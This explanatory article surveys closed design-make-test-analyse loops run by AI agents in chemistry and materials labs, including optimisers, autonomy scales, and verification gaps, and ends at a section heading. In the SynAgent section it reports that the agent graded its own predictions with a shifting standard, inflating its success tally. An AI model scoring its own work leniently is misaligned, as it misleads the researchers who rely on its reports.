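# Closed design-make-test-analyse loops run by AI agents in chemistry and materials science

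## The design-make-test-analyse cycle and what it means to close it

Chemists and materials scientists usually find a new compound, or a better way of making a known one, by repeating a design-make-test-analyse (DMTA) cycle. They choose an experiment, prepare a sample, measure it and interpret the measurement, then use what they learned to choose the next experiment. Since at least the 1980s, some laboratories have automated parts of this cycle, using robots to pipette and heat, instruments to measure, and software to pick the next experiment. Since 2023, that software has sometimes included an agent, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as databases, analysis code or instrument services. A series of cycles forms a closed loop when each result helps determine the next experiment without a person choosing it.

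### One cycle, from recipe to result

The Suzuki coupling, a textbook reaction, illustrates what passes from one stage to the next. It joins two carbon-based fragments using a palladium catalyst and a base. Bromobenzene and phenylboronic acid, for example, form biphenyl, a pair of linked benzene rings. Suppose a laboratory wants a higher yield, meaning a larger share of the biphenyl that the starting materials could in theory give.

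Design takes the goal, a list of the reagents on the shelf and the results of any earlier rounds, and produces a recipe that specifies a catalyst, a base, the amount of each, a temperature and a time. Make combines the stock solutions according to the recipe to give a vial of reaction mixture. Test runs a little of the mixture through an instrument and produces a raw signal, typically a trace with peaks in it. Analyse turns the trace into a statement about chemistry (biphenyl formed, in 35% yield, say), which goes back to Design. Design and Analyse are the dry side of the loop, which is all computation, and Make and Test are the wet side, where a person or machine handles samples.

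King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, divides the cycle more finely, into seven steps, one of which is translating a chosen experiment into an executable protocol. This separate step makes sense because a chemist can follow "Heat and shake for an hour", but a robot needs a command name, a plate position and a volume.

Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, carried out this coupling. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave it a pipetting robot and a plate of stock solutions that held several possible coupling partners, two catalysts and two bases. The agent searched the web for conditions, selected reagents, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got the name of a heater-shaker command wrong, consulted the robot's documentation and corrected the program, which then ran. Gas chromatography-mass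 spectrometry of the mixture showed a signal at 9.53 minutes whose mass spectrum matched that of pure biphenyl. This match identifies the product, but determining the yield requires a further calibration.

### What two common instruments measure

Analyse can work only with what the instrument captured, and every instrument misses something. Two of them matter most in what follows.

X-ray diffraction is the standard test for crystalline solids, such as the inorganic powders that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make. The instrument sends X-rays into the sample and records how strongly they emerge at each angle. Rays scattered by evenly spaced layers of atoms reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law, *nλ = 2d* sin *θ*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the spacing of the layers, *θ* the angle between ray and layer, and *n* a whole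 number. The resulting pattern of peaks is characteristic of the crystal structure, and software compares it with the patterns of known structures. Glassy material lacks regular layers and gives no sharp peaks, so the test can miss it. It can also miss a small amount of a second compound whose peaks overlap those of the first. And because the pattern reflects the arrangement of atoms more directly than the composition, two solids can give almost the same pattern if similar elements occupy the same sites, or if the elements are ordered in one solid and mixed in the other.

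Liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) suits mixtures in solution. A pump drives the mixture through a packed column, and different compounds emerge at different times. The mass spectrometer then gives them an electric charge and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. This yields a time and a mass for each compound that takes a charge. Isomers contain the same atoms joined up differently, so they have the same mass and cannot be distinguished by mass alone. The size of a peak does not directly give an amount either, because some compounds take a charge far more readily than others, and some hardly at all. Biphenyl does not readily take a charge in the most common type of LC-MS source, so gas chromatography, which vaporises the mixture first, works better for it.

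### Fixed automation, optimisers and agents

A pipetting robot that fills 96 wells overnight is automated, but it runs a protocol that a person wrote beforehand, and it would run the same one tomorrow if every reaction had failed. *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot*, a 2025 review of polymer laboratories, distinguishes this standard automation, which follows static protocols, from a self-driving laboratory, which changes its experiments in response to results. A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that selects the next experiment. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adds a third component, the orchestration software that schedules the machines and stores the data.

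The software that chooses the next experiment is often an optimiser, a fixed algorithm that uses a numerical model of past results. Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted kind, according to Lee and colleagues, because it finds good conditions in relatively few experiments, and laboratories can run only a limited number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*. A surrogate model predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and uncertainty into one score, and the optimiser picks the experiment with the highest score.

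Take two candidate recipes for biphenyl. The surrogate predicts a yield of 40 ± 5% for the first and 35 ± 15% for the second. A simple acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds some multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

score = predicted yield + *κ* × uncertainty

With *κ* = 1 the first recipe scores 45 and the second 50, so the optimiser chooses the second, although its predicted yield is lower. The second recipe's actual yield might be much higher than predicted, and a test will show whether it is. A larger *κ* gives more weight to uncertainty. At *κ* = 0.5 both recipes score 42.5, and below that the optimiser chooses the first. If the test of the second recipe gives a 25% yield, the surrogate lowers its prediction for that recipe and similar ones, its uncertainty about them shrinks, and the optimiser will probably choose the first recipe next.

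A closed loop depends on accurate measurements. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) reports simulations of an optimiser that used an upper-confidence-bound rule. Adding more random noise to the measurements worsened the optimiser's best result and made its surrogate model less certain. The paper concludes that running more experiments often cannot make up for imprecise ones. Systematic error is more harmful than random noise, because random noise tends to average out while systematic error keeps biasing the surrogate in the same direction.

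An optimiser works only within the variables it is given. If those are catalyst, base and temperature, it will never suggest another solvent, nor will it respond to an odd peak by requesting a different measurement. An agent can do both. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models that perform a single task on request with systems that pursue long-term goals using memory and tools. However, an agent's reasons are harder to check than a formula. Chen and colleagues recommend using the language model as a high-level controller that proposes actions, with constraint checkers and experiment controllers to verify and execute them. They warn that without these components, the model's suggestions are hard to reproduce and prone to subtle breaches of safety limits. Agents and optimisers also work well together, with the agent defining the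 search and Bayesian optimisation choosing each point.

### Who decides, who carries out, who verifies

Laboratories organise such work in campaigns, each a series of experiments with one objective, one budget and one set of permitted actions. A person approves these campaign limits before an agent may act. At each stage, it helps to ask who decides, who carries out the decision and who verifies the outcome. The answer may be a person, a robot, an optimiser or an agent, and it may differ from one cell of the table to another.

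| Stage | To decide | To carry out | To verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which conditions to try next | Calculating amounts, writing the protocol | Is the recipe safe, sensible and within the campaign limits? |
| Make | What to do when a step fails | Dosing, heating, moving samples | Does the vial hold what the recipe specified? |
| Test | Which measurement to run, with what settings | Loading and running the instrument | Did a sound sample reach a working instrument? |
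| Analyse | What the signal means | Processing the signal | Does a standard, a control or a second method agree? |

Whether the loop is closed depends on only one of the twelve cells, the decision at the Design stage. If software makes that decision from earlier results, round after round, the loop is closed, whoever fills the other eleven. Volk and Abolhasani use the word more strictly. In their scheme, a closed loop runs its experiments without human help, even to reset the equipment between them. A semi-closed loop needs a person for some steps, though the platform and algorithm still communicate directly. In a piecewise system, a person carries data and instructions between the two. These grades are useful for showing how much carrying, measuring and resetting people still do, but they do not separate platforms by who decides, because an algorithm picks the next experiment in all three.

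Neither usage covers verification, the column that published descriptions most easily leave blank. In another of Boiko and colleagues' tests, Coscientist wrote code for a liquid-chromatography run on a caffeine sample at Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial laboratory that customers operate remotely. The code was valid and the run went through, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. The researchers saw it in the results and called for automated quality control. If nobody had looked, this would have been a silent failure, a physical or analytical error that raises no alarm and enters the data as a normal result. A closed loop would then have used that result to choose its next experiment.

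If a technician carries plates from the pipetting robot to the chromatograph but software makes all the choices, the loop is still closed, although Volk and Abolhasani would call it semi-closed at most. This classification depends on the technician not filtering the results, since discarding even one cloudy vial changes the data behind the next choice. Volk and Abolhasani see such filtering as one benefit of piecewise systems, because a scientist can remove erroneous conditions along the way. In Coscientist's coupling experiment, people moved the plates by hand but, by the researchers' account, made no decisions, so the manual work did not keep the loop from being closed. However, the experiment was a single pass through the cycle and not a loop, because the chromatograms confirmed the products but did not lead to another round of couplings.

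Sometimes people prepare the plate and an agent chooses only the measurements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an LC-MS agent in Toronto that selects and interprets measurements within approved campaign limits, while the laboratory's own services keep authority over the instruments. This loop is closed around Test and Analyse, because each reading helps determine the next measurement, but open around Make, because no reading changes what goes into the wells. It is fair to call this a "closed loop" only if the description also states which stages the loop includes.

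An agent that works on archived data is the case most likely to mislead. Boiko and colleagues took two published sets of reactions in which every combination of conditions already had a measured yield, and let GPT-4 play a game against them. The model proposed conditions, received the yield from the archive and proposed again, for at most 20 rounds, which covered 5.2% of the combinations in one set and 6.9% in the other. The score was the normalised advantage:

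(yield obtained − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a yield of 65% scores 0.5. Random choice scores zero on average. GPT-4 outscored standard Bayesian optimisation on the archive of Suzuki reactions. The researchers say the gap may partly reflect a different balance between exploring and exploiting, and that GPT-4's training data may have included the archive.

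Every choice in the game followed from earlier results without human intervention, but nobody made or measured anything. Physical faults, such as a bubble entering the column, could not occur, and the agent could propose only what the archive contained. The decision process was closed only on the dry side, so good scores are evidence of skill at choosing experiments, not at running them. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,078 tasks across all four stages of the cycle, and it has the same limit because its laboratory tasks use robot simulators or previously measured data. The best of 14 language models scored 0.545 overall. The model that came twelfth overall did best at closed-loop optimisation, so all-round skill in chemistry is a poor guide to skill at picking the next experiment. Agents also often submitted chemically invalid results after running their tools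 without any error, which is a failure of verification.

*Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes an optimiser that runs without an agent to study condensates, droplets that proteins and similar molecules form in solution. Machines mix the formulations and photograph them, a learning algorithm selects the next formulations from the results, and the process repeats until the results converge. People define the initial search space. If they do no more than that, the system satisfies even the strict definition of a closed loop, without a language model. A loop can therefore be closed without an agent. Adding one widens the range of decisions the loop can include and the range of mistakes that can occur in it.

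### From Adam to agent-run laboratories

Pharmaceutical companies reportedly built rudimentary self-driving laboratories in the 1970s, but the first published closed loops in chemistry date from the 1980s. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) cites a 1982 system that adjusted its own solvents to separate organic compounds, and a 1988 robot that raised the yield of reactions between drug molecules and phosphotungstic acid. The Robot Scientist Adam, which King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned in 2005, went beyond tuning conditions and tested hypotheses. It searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, proposed candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them and compared their growth with and without added nutrients. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and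 colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. Manual experiments verified three of the 12, and the literature supported six more. Adam also reached one wrong conclusion, because its model could not represent the gene's role in regulating metabolism, which could equally explain the growth data. People were to supply only strains and consumables while Adam ran, but the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports that colleagues at Cambridge had already helped to build the yeast model and designed the basic format of the experiments. King considers Adam's successor Eve, which screened drug candidates, the true ancestor of the self-driving laboratory because it searched for good compounds rather than explanations.

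Language models entered the cycle in 2023 with Coscientist and with ChemCrow, an agent with 18 chemistry tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) credits the two with closing parts of the DMTA loop in a bounded apparatus, and cites a 2025 *Nature Communications* study in which an agent's success at answering questions did not reliably carry over to laboratory work. By late 2026 agents were revising physical experiments in response to their own results. Google's agents design molecules, test them with a pipetting robot and adjust the next round. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a *Science and Technology Daily* report, the agents in one screen mistook some molecules for an improvement until a control showed that these did not recognise the target. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. Google describes the system as a research prototype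 whose protocols and robots people still check. In a physics laboratory, agents described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) tested their own prediction about quantum spins in diamond. The first experiment agreed with the prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents ruled the result inconclusive and revised the protocol without changing the acceptance criteria, and the second experiment passed. Of these cases, this is the clearest in which agents did the verification themselves.

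### Grades of autonomy

Reviewers have tried to rate the autonomy of these loops on a scale, usually by analogy with self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020) adapted the car industry's six levels to the laboratory, with the investigator as the driver. Several scales have followed, and they do not agree. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) was written for large shared facilities, and *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) for chemistry with language models.

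| Scale | Where a closed loop sits | What the top grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias and Wahab | Level 3 or 4 of 5 | The system does all the research; people set high-level goals |
| King | Level 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 | The system finds important problems and invents methods |
| Volk and Abolhasani | Third of four grades | The system sets its own scientific objectives |
| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* | Level 4 of 5 | The system replans and recovers from failures with minimal help |
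| *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* | Level 5, the top | The system forms hypotheses, experiments and updates its model unaided |

The same laboratory can thus receive different grades. Tobias and Wahab place A-Lab at Level 4 and say that no laboratory has reached Level 5. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* places it at Level 5, judging that it works without human supervision. Tobias and Wahab give Level 3 to a mobile robot at Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives it the fourth of five grades.

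Worse, the same level can describe both a system in which an algorithm makes the decisions and one in which experts do. The condensate researchers claim Level 4 because an algorithm selects the experiments. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, places the best enzyme platforms at about Level 3 to 4 because robots do most of the work while decisions still depend on experts. Tobias and Wahab report one remedy, a grid that grades hardware and software separately before combining the grades. To reach Level 4 on this grid, a system needs an automated workflow and repeated closed-loop cycles. At Level 5, the computer must also define the search space.

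The autonomy grades do not measure whether a system's results are correct. King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from capability and reliability, because a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. For agents, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* does not give the top grade to a system that has only produced a plan. The system must also be shown to have authority to act, respond to feedback, recover from failure and stay within its constraints.

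## How agents are set up to choose the next experiment

Laboratories with the same autonomy grade can give their agents quite different jobs. In some, the agent chooses every experiment, while in others an optimiser chooses most of them and the agent filters its proposals or supervises it. Four published systems cover the main arrangements.

SynAgent has the simplest setup, with one main agent that interprets the data and picks the next run in a thin-film laboratory (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, 2026). MARS divides the work among 19 agents, according to the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's announcement *Knowledge-Driven Autonomous Materials Research via Collaborative Multi-Agent and Robotic System* (2026). *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes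 A-Lab GPSS, a newer sibling of A-Lab in which one of the agents filters an optimiser's proposals. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that builds an optimisation campaign and then supervises it.

| System | What the agent sees | What it may change | What persists between cycles | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynAgent | Past temperatures and results, recent micrographs, its own written account of the process | One temperature, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10 °C | The whole conversation, the written account, analysis code | After 18 runs |
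| MARS | The user's request, a knowledge base, results as other agents interpret them | The material's design and the synthesis protocol | The knowledge base and the changes suggested after the last round | Within 10 iterations in its reported test |
| A-Lab GPSS (optimiser-assisted agent) | 40 candidates from an optimiser and a text record of past samples | The choice among the candidates, with small edits to composition | The sample records, each with a short written note | The campaign ran for 53 days |
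| La Agente Óptima | The goal, the platform's limits, progress alerts, data files on request | The search space, the objective and the optimiser's settings | The optimiser's state on a separate server, program files, notes | At a target, at the end of an approved budget, or when a person ends it |

### One agent with tools

Takahara and colleagues used SynAgent to grow films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material that works best when its lithium and cobalt form alternating layers. By changing the temperature of the surface on which the film grows, the agent had to maximise the ratio of two X-ray diffraction peaks, which measures how well these layers have formed.

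Before each run, the agent picks a claim to test, chooses a temperature and predicts a numerical outcome. The laboratory then grows the film, records its diffraction pattern and takes an electron micrograph. The agent judges whether the result supports the prediction and rewrites a plain-language document about how temperature affects the film. Runs alternate between "verify" runs, which the agent expects to give a good film, and "falsify" runs, which it expects to fail. The falsify runs are included because language models tend to stick with their first ideas.

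The agent began with no analysis tools. After the first film, a subagent wrote one program to extract the peak ratio and another to count the bright particles that the main agent had noticed in the micrograph. Both programs were used unchanged for the other 17 films.

The agent first expected the best films near 600 °C. Its first film, made at that temperature, had a ratio of 0.001, which means essentially no order, and the agent concluded that the optimum lay lower. To challenge that conclusion, it tried 700 °C, predicting failure, and got a well-ordered film with a ratio of 35.6. It then dropped its explanation and proposed that order sets in above a threshold. On the tenth run, it predicted a ratio of 0.2 at 650 °C but measured 54.9. The best film, with a ratio of 61.6, came a few runs later at 670 °C. The final document divides the temperature range into four parts: no order below 630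 °C, a transition from 630 to 650 °C, the best films from 650 to 690 °C, and worse but still good films from 700 to 750 °C.

SynAgent's main output is a list of claims, each tied to the films that support it, which another chemist can try to refute. It produced this list in addition to an optimum and a set of measurements. An earlier campaign with the same equipment, temperatures and objective used Bayesian optimisation and also found the best condition, but it produced only the optimum and the measurements.

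It is harder to judge how much the claims add. Temperature was the only variable, so anyone who plots the 18 ratios against it can see the threshold and the window. An evenly spaced sweep of 18 films, about 32 °C apart, would also have put at least one film in the 40 °C window. The document offers explanations that the plot does not, but they are tentative. The agent suggested that particles on the low-temperature films were signs of incomplete crystallisation or segregation, but the micrographs could not show what the particles were made of. A written account would be more useful in a search over many variables, where nobody can read the pattern off a graph, but Takahara and colleagues leave that for future work. They did not run a controlled comparison with Bayesian optimisation. They also did not repeat any of the films, so the small differences within the best window may be noise.

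The agent's tally of 15 supported predictions and 3 refuted ones also needs to be read with care, because the agent judged the results itself, with no numerical tolerance, and its standard for failure changed. Early on, it counted a ratio of 35.6 as a success, which refuted a prediction of failure. Later, it counted a ratio of 40.9 at 750 °C as support for a "falsify" prediction, because by then it had seen much better films.

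### A hierarchy of specialised agents

MARS divides the cycle among five groups of agents, which share 16 tools. An Orchestrator splits the user's request into tasks and assigns them. The Scientist group retrieves knowledge and proposes a design. The Engineer group turns the design into a protocol that machines can execute, the Executor group controls the robots, and the Analyst group interprets the results and suggests changes for the next round. According to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *MARS*, one agent in the Engineer group reviews code for safety, and the system runs on GPT-4o. If every agent uses the same model, the reviewer may well miss the same problems as the agent whose code it reviews.

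A hierarchy is useful in practice because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Möller and colleagues report that one of their campaigns used 114.5 million tokens (fragments of words) of input, and that it was possible only because subagents handled parts of the work in separate conversations. The drawback is that the coordinating agent works from summaries. In MARS, the Orchestrator receives the Analyst group's interpretation of a measurement, and a mistake in that interpretation would carry over into the next plan unless an agent went back to the raw data.

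In its reported test, MARS optimised the synthesis of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny light-emitting semiconductor particles, within ten iterations. Neither SIAT nor Scripps AI Enablement gives a starting or final value, or says how many iterations a chemist or a plain optimiser would have needed, so ten might be fast or slow.

The better-known figure is 3.5 hours, the time in which SIAT says MARS "designed" a layered structure to protect perovskites from water. Scripps AI Enablement calls this 3.5 hours of "system time", compares it with four to six months by the conventional manual route, and cites a claimed speed-up of about 60 times. These numbers are inconsistent. Four months is about 2,900 hours, which is more than 800 times as long as 3.5 hours, or about 200 times as long if only 40-hour working weeks are counted. A 60-fold speed-up would mean the manual route takes 210 hours, or about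 five working weeks.

The comparison also seems to set the running time of a system that produced a design against the calendar time of a human project, which would normally include reading, waiting for equipment, failed attempts and other work. A fair comparison would time both from the same request until a sample passes the same water-stability test, and would include the time people spent preparing the knowledge base and the robots. Without that, it is clear that MARS can produce a design quickly, in 3.5 hours, but not how much sooner a laboratory would have the material.

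### Agents and an optimiser in A-Lab GPSS

A-Lab GPSS works inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox because the chlorides it makes react with traces of water. Fei and colleagues used it to look for lithium halide spinels, crystals with the general formula Li₂₋ₓM₁±ᵧCl₄, where M is one or more other metals. If lithium ions move easily through such a crystal, it could serve as a battery's solid electrolyte. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, the laboratory made and measured 352 samples. Researchers designed the first 77 to test the workflow and supply starting data, and they submitted 12 more by hand during the campaign. Agents built on GPT-5 proposed the remaining 263.

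There were three agents, of which two worked at any one time:

- The anomaly-seeking agent looks for samples with an unexpected crystal phase, or with a conductivity far from that of similar samples. It proposes a cause and designs a follow-up experiment to test it. It may change both composition and temperature.
- The pattern-seeking agent looks for trends across many samples and extends them to new compositions. It may change only the composition. Software sets the temperature, at three-quarters of the average melting point of the ingredients.
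- The optimiser-assisted agent replaced the pattern-seeking one after sample 289, when there were enough data to train an optimiser. It too may change only the composition.

For this last agent, the optimiser generates 5,000 random compositions. It scores each by predicted purity and conductivity, adds a bonus for uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for every extra element. It then picks 40 that score well and differ from one another. The agent selects those of the 40 that fit the trends it finds in the data, and may drop an element or adjust the proportions slightly. CRESt, a system for finding fuel-cell catalysts, reverses this order. According to MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information*, a language model first helps to narrow the search space and Bayesian optimisation then picks the experiment.

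Filtering led the Berkeley agent to choose experiments with more predictable results. Fei and colleagues used a statistical model trained on all earlier results to calculate how surprising each new one was. The average surprise was 1.01 for the optimiser-assisted agent, 1.61 for the pattern-seeking agent and 1.83 for the anomaly-seeking one. Lower surprise is expected when the candidates come from a model's predictions, although a surprising result can also come from a noisy measurement.

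All three agents receive the results of earlier experiments as text. Each sample's entry lists the target composition, the temperature, the phases that software identified in the X-ray pattern, the quality of that fit and the conductivity. It also contains a note in which a language model compares the outcome with the reason for the experiment. These notes are the agents' record of earlier hypotheses. When the entries became too long for one prompt, software divided them into clusters of fewer than 80 similar samples, each with 10 more from neighbouring clusters, and ran the agents separately on each cluster. The agents could therefore miss a trend that spans distant clusters.

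In one case, the division of labour worked as intended. Adding indium to an iron spinel had raised its conductivity from 0.011 to 0.027 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). To test whether the gain came from gaps in the lithium positions or from a hidden indium compound, the anomaly-seeking agent removed the indium, kept the gaps by adding extra iron, and got 0.043 mS/cm. The pattern-seeking agent then applied the same recipe to manganese and reached 0.0175 mS/cm. The main text reports this as a more than tenfold improvement over the plain manganese spinel, but the supplement lists the plain spinel's conductivity as ten times higher than the main text does, which reduces the improvement to about threefold.

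#### What the furnaces and the manual steps impose

Heating limits how fast the campaign can run. A cycle takes 21 hours on average, and each of the two furnaces holds up to six samples, which must share one heating programme. The agents therefore have to propose experiments in batches, choosing each one without results from the rest of its batch. At full load, the furnaces could have heated all 352 samples in about 26 days, so they had spare capacity.

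Batching also altered some of the experiments. To fill the furnaces, software rounds every proposed temperature to the nearest 50 °C. The anomaly-seeking agent once requested 475 °C to test whether conductivity peaked near 450 °C, but the supplement records a synthesis at 500 °C. The agent could still learn something from the sample, though it wasn't the experiment the agent had planned.

People still did some of the physical work. The robots prepared powder for X-ray diffraction, but a person sealed each sample under a plastic film inside the glovebox to protect it on the way to the diffractometer outside. Conductivity measurement was also only partly automated. Fei and colleagues say that full automation is feasible and that they chose this arrangement for its cost, robustness and flexibility. The loop around the 263 agent proposals still counts as closed because these people did not choose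 the experiments.

#### Testing the headline result

Fei and colleagues report that the number of successful samples rose from 1 of the first 75 the agent proposed (1.33%) to 4 of the last 75 (5.33%). A sample counted as successful if its conductivity was above 0.05 mS/cm, it contained more than 80% spinel by weight, and its X-ray pattern had no large unexplained peak.

That is a rise from 1 success in 75 samples to 4 in 75. Chance alone would divide five successes between two groups of 75 at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37). Five successes are too few to distinguish a real fourfold improvement from no improvement.

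Moving either threshold slightly would also change the count, and therefore the comparison. One late sample that met both thresholds was 81.3% spinel, just above the minimum. A manganese-scandium sample from the researchers' initial set was 92.8% spinel but conducted at 0.046 mS/cm, just below the conductivity threshold.

If the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. Most of the last 75 proposals came after the optimiser-assisted agent had joined, so the early and late proposals differ in method as well as in how much data informed them. A control arm could have separated these effects by using the same furnaces over the same weeks for experiments chosen at random, by an optimiser alone or by a team of chemists, but Fei and colleagues describe none. The 77 initial samples, which produced no successes, are a poor substitute because researchers chose them to cover known chemistry and to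 check that the robots could handle it, and 14 of them were random mixtures.

No sample passed 0.1 mS/cm before the eighth batch, but several did afterwards, with the best reaching 0.144 mS/cm. However, the best result so far can never fall as a campaign continues, and a random search would also set records. The campaign covered 72% of the 171 possible pairs of metals, but that figure includes pairs that the researchers' own samples had already covered.

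#### The manganese-scandium series

The sample with the highest conductivity, Li₁.₄₅Mn₀.₄₅Sc₀.₅₅Cl₄, came from a series that began with the near miss in the initial set. That sample contained equal amounts of manganese and scandium, and its X-ray pattern showed leftover starting material, a sign that the reaction had not finished. The anomaly-seeking agent raised the temperature and later adjusted the composition. The temperature change mattered, because the best composition had reached only 0.042 mS/cm at 450 °C. In the main text, the series starts at 450 °C and then rises from 500 to 550 °C, but the supplement lists 400, 450 and 500 °C.

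Part of the agent's reasoning relied on an incorrect conductivity value. When it heated the equal mixture to 500 °C, the analysis software reported 0.0022 mS/cm, about a thirtieth of the value at 450 °C. The agent suggested that equal amounts of the two metals form an ordered arrangement at that temperature, which blocks the lithium, so it designed unequal mixtures. People later reviewed the fit behind the measurement and corrected the value to 0.053 mS/cm.

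| Scandium per formula unit | Conductivity after heating at 500 °C (mS/cm) |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 0.50 | 0.0022 as first recorded, 0.053 as corrected |
| 0.55 | 0.144 |
| 0.60 | 0.128 |

With the corrected value, conductivity rises with scandium content and then levels off, with no collapse. The unequal mixtures that performed best were simply the ones with more scandium, so the agent reached a good material partly by following a wrong theory.

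The value was corrected in the database after the eighth batch, but the agent kept its theory. Sample 342, near the end of the campaign, was another attempt to explain the drop to 0.0022 mS/cm, and X-ray analysis found no spinel in it. The agent probably kept using the old value because the correction did not change the notes it had already written. Its justification for sample 318 cites an earlier note that treats the drop as an effect of ordering. The laboratory also rejected duplicate experiments, so the agent could not remake the suspicious sample, which would have been the most direct check.

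#### The impurity that would not go away

The other promising family combined manganese, iron, yttrium and indium. Its first strong sample conducted at 0.140 mS/cm, but 29% of it by weight was a second compound. Such impurities kept appearing, usually at 15 to 30%, as lithium yttrium chloride or lithium indium chloride. Both are known to conduct lithium well, and the anomaly-seeking agent suggested that they accounted for part of the high measured conductivity.

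The agent had been instructed to favour spinels, so it tried to remove the other compounds. Heating the same mixture to 450 °C instead of 400 °C replaced the indium compound with the yttrium one and cut the conductivity to 0.062 mS/cm. Swapping some of the indium for yttrium left a third of the sample as impurity. By the end of the campaign, the agents had found no way to eliminate the second compound in this family while keeping the conductivity.

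Fei and colleagues take this to suggest that the impurity is responsible for the high conductivity. One of their own samples is evidence against this, because a closely related mixture without iron appeared to be pure spinel and still reached 0.119 mS/cm. That sample might have contained an impurity that the software missed, since the researchers found such cases when they rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. The agents had only X-ray diffraction and conductivity data, and a better explanation would need measurements that show which compound the lithium travels through.

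### An agent that builds and supervises an optimiser

In La Agente Óptima, an optimiser normally chooses each experiment, not the language model. A user describes a goal in ordinary language. A coordinating agent interprets it and passes the job to a specialist agent, which writes a program for the campaign. For each experiment, the program requests a candidate from the optimiser, sends it to the laboratory, waits for the measurement and returns the result. A separate server stores every trial and the optimiser's predictions. Monitoring software alerts the coordinating agent when something needs a decision, and the agent can revise the program, restart it or propose an experiment itself.

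The agent's main advantage over an optimiser alone is that it can change the problem. In Möller and colleagues' computational search for porous materials, only 420 of the 2,800 combinations in the agent's first search space were valid. The agent detected that most could not be built, replaced the search space with one that contained only compatible parts, and carried over its earlier results. The best score then improved only slightly. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of hackathon projects, describes a smaller demonstration of the same division of labour on real equipment. The agent set up a campaign of 60 trials to improve the accuracy of a liquid-handling robot, and an optimiser chose the settings for six parameters.

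A campaign on liquid mixtures shows how the way an agent records failed trials can skew its choice of later experiments. The goal was a mixture of ethanol, water and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°, give or take one degree. The agent's program recorded every failed trial as an angle of 180°, far worse than any real result. The first failure was a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare. The optimiser treated the 180° as a measurement, and its next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol.

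Two later trials failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program entered 180° for them too. These mixtures were feasible. An experimentalist found that a light behind the droplet had shifted slightly, so the camera software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent about this during the campaign, but when it reviewed the results it worked out that a failed measurement should count as missing, not as bad. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results, with instructions to retry failures and leave them out if they failed again. A person found the physical fault and the agent corrected how its own program had recorded it, although the abstract credits the agent with having "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure".

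The campaign missed its target. The angle fell from 71.4° to 68.1°, then to 67.8° in a last experiment that the agent chose directly. The agent then judged that 65° probably could not be reached with these ingredients and advised repeating measurements and changing the formulation.

The second physical test, a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor, is closer to a controlled comparison because Möller and colleagues could compare it with a human-directed Bayesian optimisation campaign on the same reaction and equipment.

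| | Agent-run campaign | Human-directed campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on materials | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with zero yield | 2 | 27 |

The agent's campaign used 39% of the starting material and cost 13% less in total, although the language model cost more than the chemicals. It also found conditions that wasted less reagent. People achieved better yields, even at equal spending. This may be partly because, for the first 20 experiments, the operator had asked the agent for greener conditions as well as a high yield. When the operator dropped the request for greener conditions, the next experiment raised the best yield from 48.5% to 58.8%. The agent ran only three experiments aimed at yield alone before the campaign ended, so it is unclear how much further it would have got.

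The agent worked with an operator, who took 69 turns in the conversation over five days. The program's only automatic stopping rule was to halt after five zero-yield results in a row, on the reasoning that such a streak was more likely to come from a broken instrument than from bad chemistry.

### How much of the choosing to leave to an optimiser

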